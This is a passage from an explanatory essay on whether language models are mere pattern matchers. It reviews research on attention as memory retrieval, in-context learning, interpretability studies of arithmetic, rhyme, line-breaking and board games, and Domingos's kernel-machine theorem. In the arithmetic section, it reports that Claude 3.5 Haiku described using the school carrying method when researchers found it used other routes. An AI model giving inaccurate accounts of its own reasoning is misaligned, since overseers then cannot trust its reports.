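where x is the list of numbers at a position, and kᵢ and vᵢ are lists of parameters. The product kᵢ · x measures how well x matches the stored key kᵢ. If the result is positive, the network adds the stored value vᵢ in proportion to it. A key might respond to text about the Eiffel Tower, for example, and its value might make "Paris" more likely. Attention does much the same, except that it gets its keys and values from the prompt and uses softmax instead of setting negative scores to zero.

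The description "matching followed by retrieval" can fit almost everything in a transformer, but it also fits most other neural networks, including the two-layer network that computes XOR. In that network, the first unit has the key (1, 1) and the value 1, and the second has the same key, a threshold of 1 and the value −2. Calling these units memories is accurate, but it leaves out the fact that together they compute XOR.

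### What many matches in sequence can do

A description can be true of every part of a system and still be wrong about the whole. Parity shows how this works with matching. A nearest-neighbour program that compares whole strings fails at parity, but a machine can solve it with a memory of only four entries:

| Key | Value |
|---|---|
| even, 0 | even |
| even, 1 | odd |
| odd, 0 | odd |
| odd, 1 | even |

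Suppose a machine starts in the state "even" and, for each symbol, looks up its next state using its current state and that symbol. On the string 1011 it goes through "odd", "odd", "even" and "odd". The final state is correct because the string has three 1s.

The machine can do this by similarity. If each agreement between query and key adds 10 to the score, the right entry scores 20, two others score 10 and the last scores 0. Softmax then gives the right entry a weight of about 0.9999. If the machine rounds each result to the nearest state, it can handle strings of any length. Every step is a similarity match, but together the steps compute something that matching whole strings cannot.

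Poggio and Buchet (2026), in *Are Transformers Just "Stochastic Parrots"?*, generalise this idea. Their associative Turing machine repeatedly forms a query from its current state, retrieves a blend of the most relevant items in memory, and passes the result through a function that sets its next state. They state that such a machine can solve any problem an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. In their account of a transformer, attention does the retrieval and the small neural network computes the next state.

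The argument counters the view that a system made of matching operations can only match. *From Associative Memories to Powerful Machines*, an older and more sceptical memo from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared deep networks to approximate look-up tables that are too weak to account for language or logic. But even it proposed adding recurrence and hidden states as the remedy, so that one retrieval could feed the next.

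But Poggio and Buchet go too far when they write that a transformer "is" this process. Their machine repeats its cycle for as long as necessary, whereas one forward pass goes through a fixed number of layers. A transformer can loop this way only by writing tokens and reading them back, as in the formal results on chain of thought. Poggio and Buchet also describe the keys and values in attention as the stored program, but a transformer computes those anew for every prompt and stores only the parameters that produce them.

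"Turing complete" can also mean different things. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) separates results that allow a different transformer for each input length from stronger results about one fixed transformer for all lengths. The weaker results do little to show that transformers are more than look-up tables, because there are finitely many possible inputs of each length, and a separate table for each length would also give all the right answers.

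*On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures* (2019) proves that the original transformer design is Turing complete, but notes that this does not ensure that a network can learn algorithms in practice. Induction heads offer modest evidence that training does produce composition, because the second head can find the right token only if the first has moved information to that token.

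### Recalling items from the prompt

To measure what attention contributes, Arora and colleagues trained 17 language models on the same text, using five designs and sizes from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some of the models replaced attention with convolution and gating, which multiplies a signal by a transformed copy of itself. At the time, several such designs seemed nearly as good as transformers.

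Arora and colleagues compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. They looked separately at tokens that completed a pair already present in the prompt, such as "Rice" in the second "Tim Rice", leaving out pairs that were common in the training text. These tokens made up 6.4 percent of the total but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap between the gated convolutions and attention. On them, a transformer with 70 million parameters had a perplexity of 2.41, while Hyena, a convolutional model twenty times as large, had 3.43.

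To find out why, the researchers trained two-layer networks on lists of paired symbols followed by several queries. Given "A 4 B 3 C 6", for example, the network has to answer 4 for A and 6 for C. Attention solved the task perfectly with 64 numbers per position, for sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. The gated convolutions reached 90 percent accuracy only with at least as many numbers per position as the sequence had tokens. The distance between a query and its match varies between texts, but a fixed filter can't adjust how far back it reaches.

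Models that update a running state, such as recurrent networks, have a related problem. Bhattamishra considers a task in which the model reads N symbols and then has to return the one at a given position. A one-layer transformer can do this with a size that grows only as a power of log N. In recurrent networks and similar designs, the number of values in the state has to grow in proportion to N, however many layers they have, because the model has to store the whole sequence before it receives the position. A transformer can look up the symbol afterward.

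Arora and colleagues then added attention to three layers of a simple gated convolution, which made up about 6 percent of its layers. The models in this comparison all had roughly 350 to 365 million parameters:

| Model | Perplexity on all tokens | On repeated pairs | On other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9.44 | 1.98 | 10.62 |
| Simple gated convolution | 11.01 | 5.98 | 11.52 |
| With attention at random tokens | 12.94 | 6.17 | 13.62 |
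| With attention at repeated tokens only | 9.54 | 2.35 | 10.50 |
| With full attention in three layers | 8.59 | 1.95 | 8.91 |

Using attention only where a program found, by exact matching, that the current token had occurred before nearly closed the gap with the transformer. At this size, much of attention's advantage on ordinary text therefore came from finding repetitions and copying what followed, which supports the label "pattern matching". But full attention in the same three layers also improved predictions for the other tokens, from 11.52 to 8.91, so it was useful for more than literal repetition. Arora and colleagues note that language models often need to recall looser matches, such as synonyms, which their test does not count.

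### Learning a new automaton from the prompt

Akyürek, Wang and colleagues (2024) set a harder task in *In-Context Language Learning*. They generated random automata with 4 to 12 states and alphabets of up to 18 symbols. Each prompt contained 10 to 20 strings produced by one automaton, and the network had to predict each next symbol. A prediction counted as correct if the automaton allowed that symbol. The test automata did not appear in training, so a network could not succeed by memorising them.

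Of ten designs tested on learning an unfamiliar automaton from examples in the prompt, the transformer did best by a clear margin. Most of the others did worse than a simple n-gram program unless they had a lot of training data. When the task was to learn a single fixed automaton, however, recurrent networks learned parity and the flip-flop task more reliably than transformers did. Learning an unfamiliar automaton depends more on finding relevant passages in the prompt, which attention makes easy.

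Akyürek and colleagues then examined how one eight-layer transformer did this. Heads in the second and third layers each attended to the previous token. A head in the fifth layer used this to find earlier places where the last two symbols had occurred, and attended to the symbol that came next. The researchers call this an n-gram head, and it extends the induction head from matching one token to matching two. The head did not seem to pick out places where the automaton had been in the same state, though it should have if the network were working out the automaton itself.

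The predictions of a larger, 12-layer transformer also looked like n-gram predictions. On a scale from 0 to 1, they differed by 0.21 from those of a program that used the last two symbols, and by 0.31 from those of a standard algorithm for inferring the automaton. The closest match, at 0.16, was a small network that received only n-gram statistics from the prompt and learned how to weight them. But the researchers could tell whether two positions corresponded to the same state of the automaton better from a transformer's internal numbers than from those of the other designs. The transformer therefore had some information about the states, even if its predictions mostly followed the n-grams.

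Akyürek and colleagues tested whether n-gram heads explained the transformer's lead by adding them to RetNet and GLA, two designs that compress earlier text into a running state. The added heads matched the last one, two or three tokens.

| Design | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with n-gram heads |
|---|---|---|
| RetNet | 0.800 | 0.940 |
| GLA | 0.526 | 0.946 |
| Transformer | 0.926 | not tested |

Both designs overtook the ordinary transformer. This is strong evidence that, for small networks trained only on random automata, the transformer's lead came from matching patterns in the prompt. Dai and colleagues similarly found that language models predict hidden Markov sequences with something like a soft n-gram.

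The same heads also lowered perplexity on natural text. In language models with 340 million parameters, it fell from 16.55 to 15.86 for RetNet, from 15.65 to 15.24 for GLA, and from 16.96 to 15.82 for the transformer, which improved the most. Ordinary training had evidently not made the transformer as good at exact matching as it could be at that size. Similarly, the transformers trained on ELIZA's conversations only approximated ELIZA's copying.

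## What trained models have been found to compute inside

Akyürek and colleagues explained their transformer's predictions by finding the attention heads responsible for them. Researchers have used similar methods to study how models do arithmetic, choose rhymes, break lines and follow board games. The mechanisms they have found range from an exact trigonometric rule to a large collection of rules of thumb.

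### How researchers test what a model computes

These studies usually start by locating a representation, a pattern in the network's internal numbers that stands for something, such as a digit or a place. Researchers may fit a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts the digit or place from the numbers at one layer. They may also use a second network to describe the first network's activity as a large set of features. Each feature is active on few inputs, and researchers label it by looking at the texts that activate it.

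Next, researchers change the representation while the model runs. In ablation, they set the activations in part of the network to zero or to their average value. In patching, they replace those activations with the ones from a different prompt. They can also strengthen or weaken a single feature. If the output changes as they predicted, the model probably uses the representation as they supposed. This step matters because a probe can find information that the model doesn't use, as happened with the belief state in OLMo-2-1B.

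A successful intervention shows that a mechanism contributes to the answers on the prompts tested, but other mechanisms may contribute as well. A strong intervention can also push the network into a state that never arises in normal use. Researchers can only test hypotheses they have thought of, so failing to find a rule is weak evidence that there isn't one.

### Modular addition by rotation

The clearest example of a learned rule comes from a very small model. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. For a long period it only memorised these examples, but it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right.

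Nanda and colleagues found that it adds by rotating around circles:

1. It places each number on several circles. On circle k, the number a sits at ka/113 of a full turn. This network mainly used five circles, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.
2. It adds the two angles. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and combines them using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
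3. It gives each possible answer c a score, the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) over the five circles. Each cosine is exactly 1 when c is the right answer.

Take 100 + 50 on circle 14. The number 100 sits at 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. The number 50 sits at 6 full turns and 22/113. Together they end up 66/113 of the way round, which is also where 37 sits. Here are the scores of three possible answers, with the five circles weighted equally for simplicity:

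| Possible answer | Score on circle 14 | Total over five circles |
|---|---|---|
| 37 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 45 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 38 | 0.712 | −1.97 |

Circle 14 alone barely separates 37 from 45, but the five circles together separate them easily.

To test this account, Nanda and colleagues removed parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies raised the loss sharply, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 percent. They also removed, from the output of the small neural network, the ten directions that carry the five cosines and sines. This raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than giving all 113 answers equal probability (4.73).

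This network was not doing exact matching, since most of the sums it solved were absent from its training data. Substitution matching, as Chang and colleagues define it, doesn't explain those answers either. Two different numbers never give the same result when added to the same third number, so no number can be substituted for another, and coverage contains only the training examples. Treating a + b and b + a as the same sum would extend coverage to about 30 percent of the unseen pairs, those that appeared in training in reverse order. The network's last step does resemble similarity matching, because it compares an angle with a stored angle for each answer, but the network has to compute the first angle by adding.

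*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) uses a frequency analysis suited to multiplication and finds that a network multiplying modulo a prime converts each number to an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. Earlier work missed this rule and suggested a less interpretable method, because the networks' internal numbers seemed to use every frequency at once. The paper attributes this to the wrong kind of frequency analysis.

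### Recall and rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. They trained a second network with 30 million features to imitate parts of Claude, and used the connections between features to form hypotheses about how the model works. They then tested the hypotheses by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

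"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The model answered "Austin", and the researchers found active features for Texas inside it, although the prompt doesn't mention Texas. When they suppressed these features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin", which operated alongside the route through Texas.

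A model that had only memorised the sentence would not be expected to switch to Sacramento. But the result is compatible with substitution matching, since Chang and colleagues' networks also formed a hidden intermediate value.

These intermediate features can be quite abstract. When researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, it used many of the same features in all three languages. They then replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot" taken from an English prompt, and the model gave the opposite of "hot" in each language. It was matching something closer to meaning than to spelling. However, to make the model give synonyms instead of opposites, the researchers had to activate the synonym features at six times their normal strength.

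In a poetry experiment, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" there, Claude wrote a line leading to "habit" instead, with different words in the middle as well as at the end. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with the chosen word 70 percent of the time.

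The researchers found such planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans. Still, the experiment shows that a next-token predictor can prepare for words further ahead. It is weaker evidence against similarity matching, because the model could have found "rabbit" by its association with both carrots and the sound of "grab it". But the model then fitted the rest of the line to that word, which takes more than finding a rhyme.

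### Counting characters

Claude 3.5 Haiku can also continue text with a fixed line width, breaking each line before it gets too long. Suppose a line can hold 50 characters and 46 have been used. A space and the word "however" need eight more, so the model should start a new line. But it receives tokens, not characters, so it has to use each token's length to keep a running count of characters.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a language model predicts where a line of text will break. The model adds up token lengths and represents the total as a position along a curve in its internal space. Different features respond to different ranges of the count, as place cells in an animal's brain respond to different locations. Attention heads then rotate this representation to estimate how much room is left on the line. The researchers confirmed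 their account by intervening on the model. They also found character sequences, which they call visual illusions, that disrupt the count.

Exact matching would not explain how the model chooses where to break a line, since the right place depends on the width of the earlier lines as well as on the words. The features for different ranges are a form of similarity matching, but they match a total the model has computed.

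### Arithmetic by rules of thumb

The same model adds ordinary numbers in a way that looks more like pattern matching. For 36 + 59, Lindsey and colleagues found two routes. One estimates that the answer is near 92. The other uses the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers found no sign of that method, only the same two routes as before.

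The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in very different texts. In one, a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model had to predict the publication year. The volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal was founded ends in 9, so the publication year should end in 5, as in 1995. Replacing the feature with one for 9 plus 9 changed the prediction to 1998. The model had therefore learned a reusable fact about digits, not just memorised answers to sums written with a plus sign.

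*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) found that four open models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, do arithmetic using many simple rules. On "226 − 68 =", one neuron in Llama3-8B responds because the result is between 150 and 180, and raises the probability of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other properties of the numbers or the result, such as the first number being even. Each rule adds a little support for some answers, and the model gives the answer with the most support. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics" because the rules work side by side in no particular order.

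About 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to explain most of the model's arithmetic, and an automatic procedure matched 91 percent of them to a recognisable rule. To test the rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums the rule applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, and generally fell less on other sums. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to a sum lowered accuracy more than switching off the same number from rules that didn't.

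The rules also help explain the model's errors. On average, they gave the correct answer slightly less support in sums the model got wrong than in sums it got right, partly because some neurons failed to respond when they should have. The sums it got wrong did not have fewer applicable rules.

This mechanism fits the label "pattern matcher" better than the others described here. Each neuron acts as a rule that responds to a type of input and promotes the answers associated with it, so the model should be reliable where many rules agree and fail unpredictably elsewhere. The model is still not a look-up table, and some of the patterns require arithmetic to detect. For example, a neuron that responds when the difference between two numbers is between 150 and 180 depends on both numbers and in effect does a rough subtraction.

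Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the categories of rules, so a neater description may exist, as one did for modular multiplication. They also studied models that read numbers such as 226 as single tokens. A model that reads one digit at a time might learn to carry more easily.

### Boards and orbits

Some researchers argue that models learn more than patterns in sequences and form world models, which are internal representations of the situation that produced the sequence. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it the board or the rules. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal numbers. When they changed those numbers to represent a different board, the network predicted moves that were legal on that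 board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that such findings settle the matter. A probe may be able to read several descriptions of the situation from the same network, but it does not show which one the network uses. They therefore tested how networks extend what they have learned to new tasks.

In the simplest version of their test, they give each possible board a random label, 0 or 1, train the network on a few labelled games, and then have it label other games. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents each game by its board should give those games the same label. They repeat this with many random labellings to get two scores: how often games with the same board get the same label, and how often games with different boards get different labels.

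The Othello networks grouped games by which moves were legal next rather than by the state of the board. This is compatible with Li's result, because a network can compute the board state to find the legal moves and still rely mainly on the legal moves when it learns something new.

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, written as sequences of coordinates. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small set of true gravitational forces and had it predict others. Its predictions were poor. The formulas that best fit them did not resemble Newton's law, F = Gm₁m₂/r², and changed with the sample of data. The researchers conclude that the network had learned separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

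*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, notes that even a transformer the size of GPT-2, trained on 20 billion tokens, did not learn to represent gravitational forces, and that the reason was unclear. One possible reason is that its training rewarded only correct positions, which can be predicted without representing forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity.

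The experiment is good evidence that accurate prediction does not require knowledge of the underlying law. It is less clear whether the network was matching patterns. The network could not have looked up orbits from unfamiliar solar systems, but matching them to similar orbits might still work well, because similar orbits continue in similar ways. A geometric rule like Kepler's would also work, and the force test does not distinguish between the two methods.

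### Symbols inside language models

Traditional computer programs use symbols that can stand for anything, such as the variables in x + y = y + x. Critics of neural networks have long argued that human reasoning needs something similar. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for it in Llama3-70B. They gave the model two examples of a rule and asked it to complete a third. For example, after "river lamp river" and "stone cup stone", "tree boat" should continue with "tree". The words were random, and the model got 95 percent of these problems right.

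Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that work in sequence:

1. Heads in early layers compare the words in each example and represent the last one by its role, as a repeat of the first word or of the second.
2. Heads in the middle layers use these roles to predict which role comes next.
3. Heads in later layers find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from words, the researchers built pairs of prompts in which the same word had different roles. When they copied the output of the relevant early or middle heads from one prompt to the other, the model's answer shifted towards the word that fitted the other rule. Removing the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero. The heads that predict roles were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, which match the words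 themselves.

Yang and colleagues consider their results "strikingly at odds" with the idea that language models are mere stochastic parrots. The model did more than repeat familiar combinations of words, but exact matching can also handle rules of this kind. Many programming languages let a regular expression refer back to text it has already matched, so a programmer can write one pattern that fits both "river lamp river" and "stone cup stone". The model, however, works out which pattern to apply from two examples. Its roles were also not fully abstract, since the heads that represent them kept some information about the particular words. That could help explain why the content of a problem sometimes affects a model's reasoning.

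Tom McCoy's group at Yale studied a wider range of tasks. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a problem about word order. If a network represented a sentence by adding up numbers for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would look the same. A solution from 1990 is to multiply the numbers for each word by numbers for its role before adding:

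W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a list of numbers representing a word, rᵢ is a list representing its role, and ⊗ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. W and b rescale and shift the result. If A is 1, C is 3, the role "first" is (1, 0) and the role "second" is (0, 1), then "CA" becomes 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" becomes (1, 3).

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal numbers of several networks. Their most extensive test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks, including arithmetic, logic, short Python programs and grammatical changes to sentences. They replaced the model's numbers with the formula's at every layer, but only for the part of the prompt that varied between problems. Average accuracy on each task stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the model's normal score.

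They then edited single parts of the formula. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model normally answers −14. After they changed the representation of 3 to that of 8, it answered −34. They also moved "polite" from the tourists to the economists in "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model continued as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 percent of the time.

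This is strong evidence that the model tracks which word has which role, and it rules out matching that depends only on which words are present. McCoy and colleagues call the structure approximately symbolic because the edits don't always work, as they would in a true symbol system.

Their study shows how the model represents a problem but doesn't establish how it solves one. The formula adds a separate term for each number, so it can't include the product of two numbers. The model must do the multiplication afterwards, and it could still use rules of thumb like those in Llama3. A model can therefore have orderly representations and still compute with them in a way that resembles pattern matching. McCoy and colleagues also note that neural networks often fail on new combinations of familiar words and roles. They suggest that training may produce orderly representations only for the combinations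 it includes.

### How far these findings extend

A mechanism found in one network may be absent from another that does the same task. Even for modular addition, different training settings can produce different mechanisms, according to work reviewed in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025). In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) compared several open large language models and found that they differ in how well they place line breaks, and that size alone does not determine this ability.

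Models can also represent related tasks differently. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curved lines in three open models on four other tasks, such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. The curves appeared when the model could get the quantity from individual tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or work out meaning, the representations were more complicated or had no clear structure.

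Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they present are successes. The computations researchers can explain may be unusually tidy, so these examples can show that a model sometimes follows a rule, but not how often.

The computing required limits the range of models researchers can study. McCoy and colleagues' analysis of GPT-OSS-20b took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, and that model is much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Most of the experiments also used short prompts with short answers. A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, so even a complete account of how it computes each token would not explain how it selects the steps or detects its mistakes.

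## What training by gradient descent says about the finished model

One common argument for calling language models pattern matchers is based on their training by gradient descent rather than on their internal workings or mistakes.

### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent changes a model's parameters by the rule

wₛ₊₁ = wₛ − ε∇L(wₛ)

where wₛ is the list of parameters after s steps, L is the loss and ε is the step size. The gradient ∇L gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly. Subtracting it moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

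Suppose a toy model has a single parameter w and gives the true next token the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). If w starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the first step goes like this:

1. The probability is 0.5, so the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69.
2. For this formula, the gradient is p − 1, which is −0.5.
3. The new value of w is 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5.
4. The probability rises to about 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

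A second step takes w to about 0.88 and the probability to about 0.71. Training a language model uses the same procedure, but with billions of parameters and a gradient averaged over many positions in the text.

The gradient depends only on how the loss changes near the current parameters, and the update rule doesn't specify what kind of computation should lower it. Gradient descent will strengthen a memorised answer or improve a procedure for carrying tens if doing so lowers the loss. The modular addition network that Nanda and colleagues studied first memorised its examples and later learned to add by rotation, under the same training procedure.

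### The argument from training

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers trained the model to predict text.
2. Such training captures only statistical regularities.
3. So the model is a pattern matcher.

Kelsey Piper points out that the first premise leaves out post-training. A reader commenting on her column in The Argument replies that models are next-token predictors at every stage, that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of their predictions, and that almost all of a model's information is already in the base model. Even if the reader is right, the argument still depends on its second premise.

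"Statistical regularities" may or may not include rules such as those of arithmetic. In a text full of correct sums, the answers consistently obey those rules, and a model that can add will predict the text better than one that can't. If such rules count as regularities, the second premise is plausible, but the conclusion holds only in the wide sense of "pattern matching", which excludes almost nothing.

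If "statistical regularities" means only which tokens tend to occur together, the conclusion is more interesting, but the premise is false as a general claim about this kind of training. The modular addition network learned its rule from examples alone. This shows that training on examples doesn't prevent a network from learning a rule, but the network was tiny and did only one task, so it doesn't show that language models learn such rules.

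### The objective and the system it produced

Several critics reply that people who make this argument confuse what training rewards with what it produces. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, uses a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr, who held that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels: the problem it solves, the representations and procedures it uses, and the physical machinery that runs them. Kelly thinks "pattern matching" describes the first level reasonably well but barely describes the second. He compares it to describing a river as "just gravity acting on water", which is true but doesn't explain the river's course.

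Kelly may concede too much here. Calling a model a "pattern matcher" is usually a claim about its method, which belongs to Marr's second level, so the training objective alone is not enough to establish it.

Scott Alexander makes a similar point in Astral Codex Ten by comparing training with evolution. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a maths problem is not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can take a vow of celibacy. Alexander adds that the closer parallel to next-token prediction is predictive coding, the theory that the brain learns by trying to predict its next sensory input. He also cites the study of how Claude predicts line breaks, a literal next-token prediction task for which the model developed an elaborate internal mechanism.

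The comparison with evolution doesn't depend on predictive coding being correct. It shows that a system can work in ways that its selection criterion doesn't specify. But it doesn't show that language models reason, because selection for one outcome can produce simple reflexes as well as general abilities. Evolution also produced frogs that snap at almost any small moving object.

Piper's own example is less convincing. She points out in The Argument that a chatbot can write grammatical but deliberately surprising text, and concludes that next-token prediction is an ability the model can use rather than what the model is. But a very good next-token predictor would also write surprising text when asked, because such text is the likely continuation of the request.

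Defenders of the argument can answer that the objective still limits what a model is likely to learn, even if it doesn't determine the method. Pretraining lowers the average loss over all positions in the text, so rare problems count for little. If a rule raised the probability of the true token from 0.01 to 0.99 at only one position in a million, learning it would lower the average loss by about 0.0000046. Raising the probability of a common word from 0.50 to 0.51 at one position in twenty would lower it about 200 times as much.

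Kelly accepts this point. Citing McCoy and colleagues (2024), he says several weaknesses follow directly from the training objective, including a preference for probable continuations over accurate ones and worse performance on rare or counterfactual tasks. This is a good reason to expect such weaknesses, but it is about what a model is likely to learn and how well, so it doesn't support the stronger claim that gradient descent can produce only pattern matchers.

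### Domingos's theorem

The best technical case for that stronger claim is a theorem by Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*. A kernel machine is a program that answers by comparing a new input x with stored training examples xᵢ:

y = g(Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b)

The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Each aᵢ is the weight of one example, b is a constant, and g is an optional final function. One common kernel is near 1 when two inputs are close together and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With that kernel, the program does similarity matching in the ordinary sense.

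The theorem says that as the step size of gradient descent approaches zero, the output of the trained model approaches

y = Σᵢ aᵢK(x, xᵢ) + b

where b is now the output of the model before training, and K is what Domingos calls the path kernel:

K(x, x′) = ∫ ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) dt

Here ∇y(x) lists how much the model's output for x would change if each parameter increased slightly. The product ∇y(x) · ∇y(x′) is large when changing the parameters affects the outputs for x and x′ in similar ways. The integral adds up these products over training.

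The proof tracks how each training example changes the model's output. In one small step of size ε, example xᵢ moves the parameters by −εL′ᵢ∇y(xᵢ), where L′ᵢ is how fast the loss on that example rises with the model's output y(xᵢ). This changes the output for a new input x by about −εL′ᵢ∇y(xᵢ) · ∇y(x). Adding these changes over all examples and steps to the initial model's output for x gives the trained model's output.

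A model with one parameter, y = wx, shows how this works. Suppose that w starts at 0 and there are two training examples, an input of 1 with the answer 2 and an input of 2 with the answer 4. The loss is half the sum of the squared errors, and the step size is 0.1. Since ∇y(x) is just x, the similarity of two inputs at each step is their product. After one step, the prediction for an input of 3 is:

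| Training input | Error before the step | Weight (0.1 × error) | Similarity to 3 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.4 | 6 | 2.4 |

The contributions add up to 3. Gradient descent gives the same answer directly, because the step changes w from 0 to 1. Over many steps, w approaches 2, and the total weights approach 0.4 and 0.8.

Domingos takes the theorem to mean that a deep network in effect stores its training examples, superimposed in its parameters, and matches each new input against all of them at once. He thinks this explains why networks sometimes reproduce whole training examples and why they can fail on inputs unlike those in training. He also says the theorem casts doubt on the common view that deep learning discovers new representations of data.

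### Why a kernel machine need not match by resemblance

The one-parameter model is exactly a kernel machine, but it has also learned the rule "double the input". Given 100, it computes 0.4 × 100 + 0.8 × 200 = 200, although 100 is far from its training examples. Its kernel is the product of two inputs, which doesn't fall as the inputs move apart. So being a kernel machine doesn't by itself confine a model to inputs that resemble its examples.

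Domingos notes that inputs can be far apart and still count as similar under the path kernel. His example is the peaks of a sine wave, which are all close together when compared by gradients. Nobody chooses a deep network's kernel in advance. The gradients depend on the current parameters, so the measure of similarity changes as the network learns.

Courtois, Morel and Arias (2022), in *Can neural networks extrapolate?*, note that if a network's last layer is linear, the gradient for its weights is the output of the layers before it. The kernel compares inputs by their gradients, so it also compares the representations those earlier layers have learned. If they have learned to work out whether a sum is odd or even, two sums can count as similar because both are even. Domingos argues that the features are only gradients of a function fixed in advance, and that training just selects among them.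 The form of the function is fixed, but selecting parameters that compute whether a sum is odd is a way of learning to represent that property.

Domingos acknowledges that the theorem also departs from the definition of a kernel machine. In an ordinary kernel machine, the weights aᵢ and the constant b are the same for every input, but in his theorem they depend on x. Each aᵢ is the negative of a weighted average of L′ᵢ over training, with more weight on moments when the model treated x and xᵢ as similar.

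Because the weights can depend on the input, any function can be written in this form, so the form alone tells us almost nothing about the model. For any function f, m training examples and any kernel K that is never zero, setting aᵢ(x) = f(x)/(mK(x, xᵢ)) and b = 0 makes the sum equal f(x) exactly. Domingos's weights are not arbitrary, since they come from the training process, but the resemblance to the kernel-machine formula does not show that the model works like an ordinary kernel machine. Courtois and colleagues call the dependence on x "difficult to interpret" and prefer to say that the model's rate of change is a kernel machine at each moment of training.

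### Exact versions of the theorem

Courtois and colleagues also extended the result to steps of ordinary size, with an error that is at most proportional to the sum of the squared step sizes. Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2023), in *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models*, removed the error altogether. During each training step, they keep the gradients for the training examples fixed and average the gradient for the new input along the straight line from the old parameters to the new ones. This gives

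y = Σₛ Σᵢ aᵢ,ₛKₛ(x, xᵢ) + b

with a separate kernel Kₛ for each training step s. The weights no longer depend on x, and b is constant if the untrained model gives the same output for every input. The researchers ensured this by setting the last layer's weights to zero before training.

In general, the formula is a collection of kernel machines, one for each training step. Bell and colleagues criticise Domingos's version for not providing a single kernel, and show that theirs reduces to a single kernel machine for classifiers trained with the usual loss, minus the logarithm of the probability of the right answer. They do this by treating the log probabilities as the model's output, which keeps the slope of the loss constant. The formula matched a small network to within the computer's numerical precision. For a network that read handwritten digits, a close match required 200 points along each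 step, while an approximation like Domingos's, with one point per step, was visibly off.

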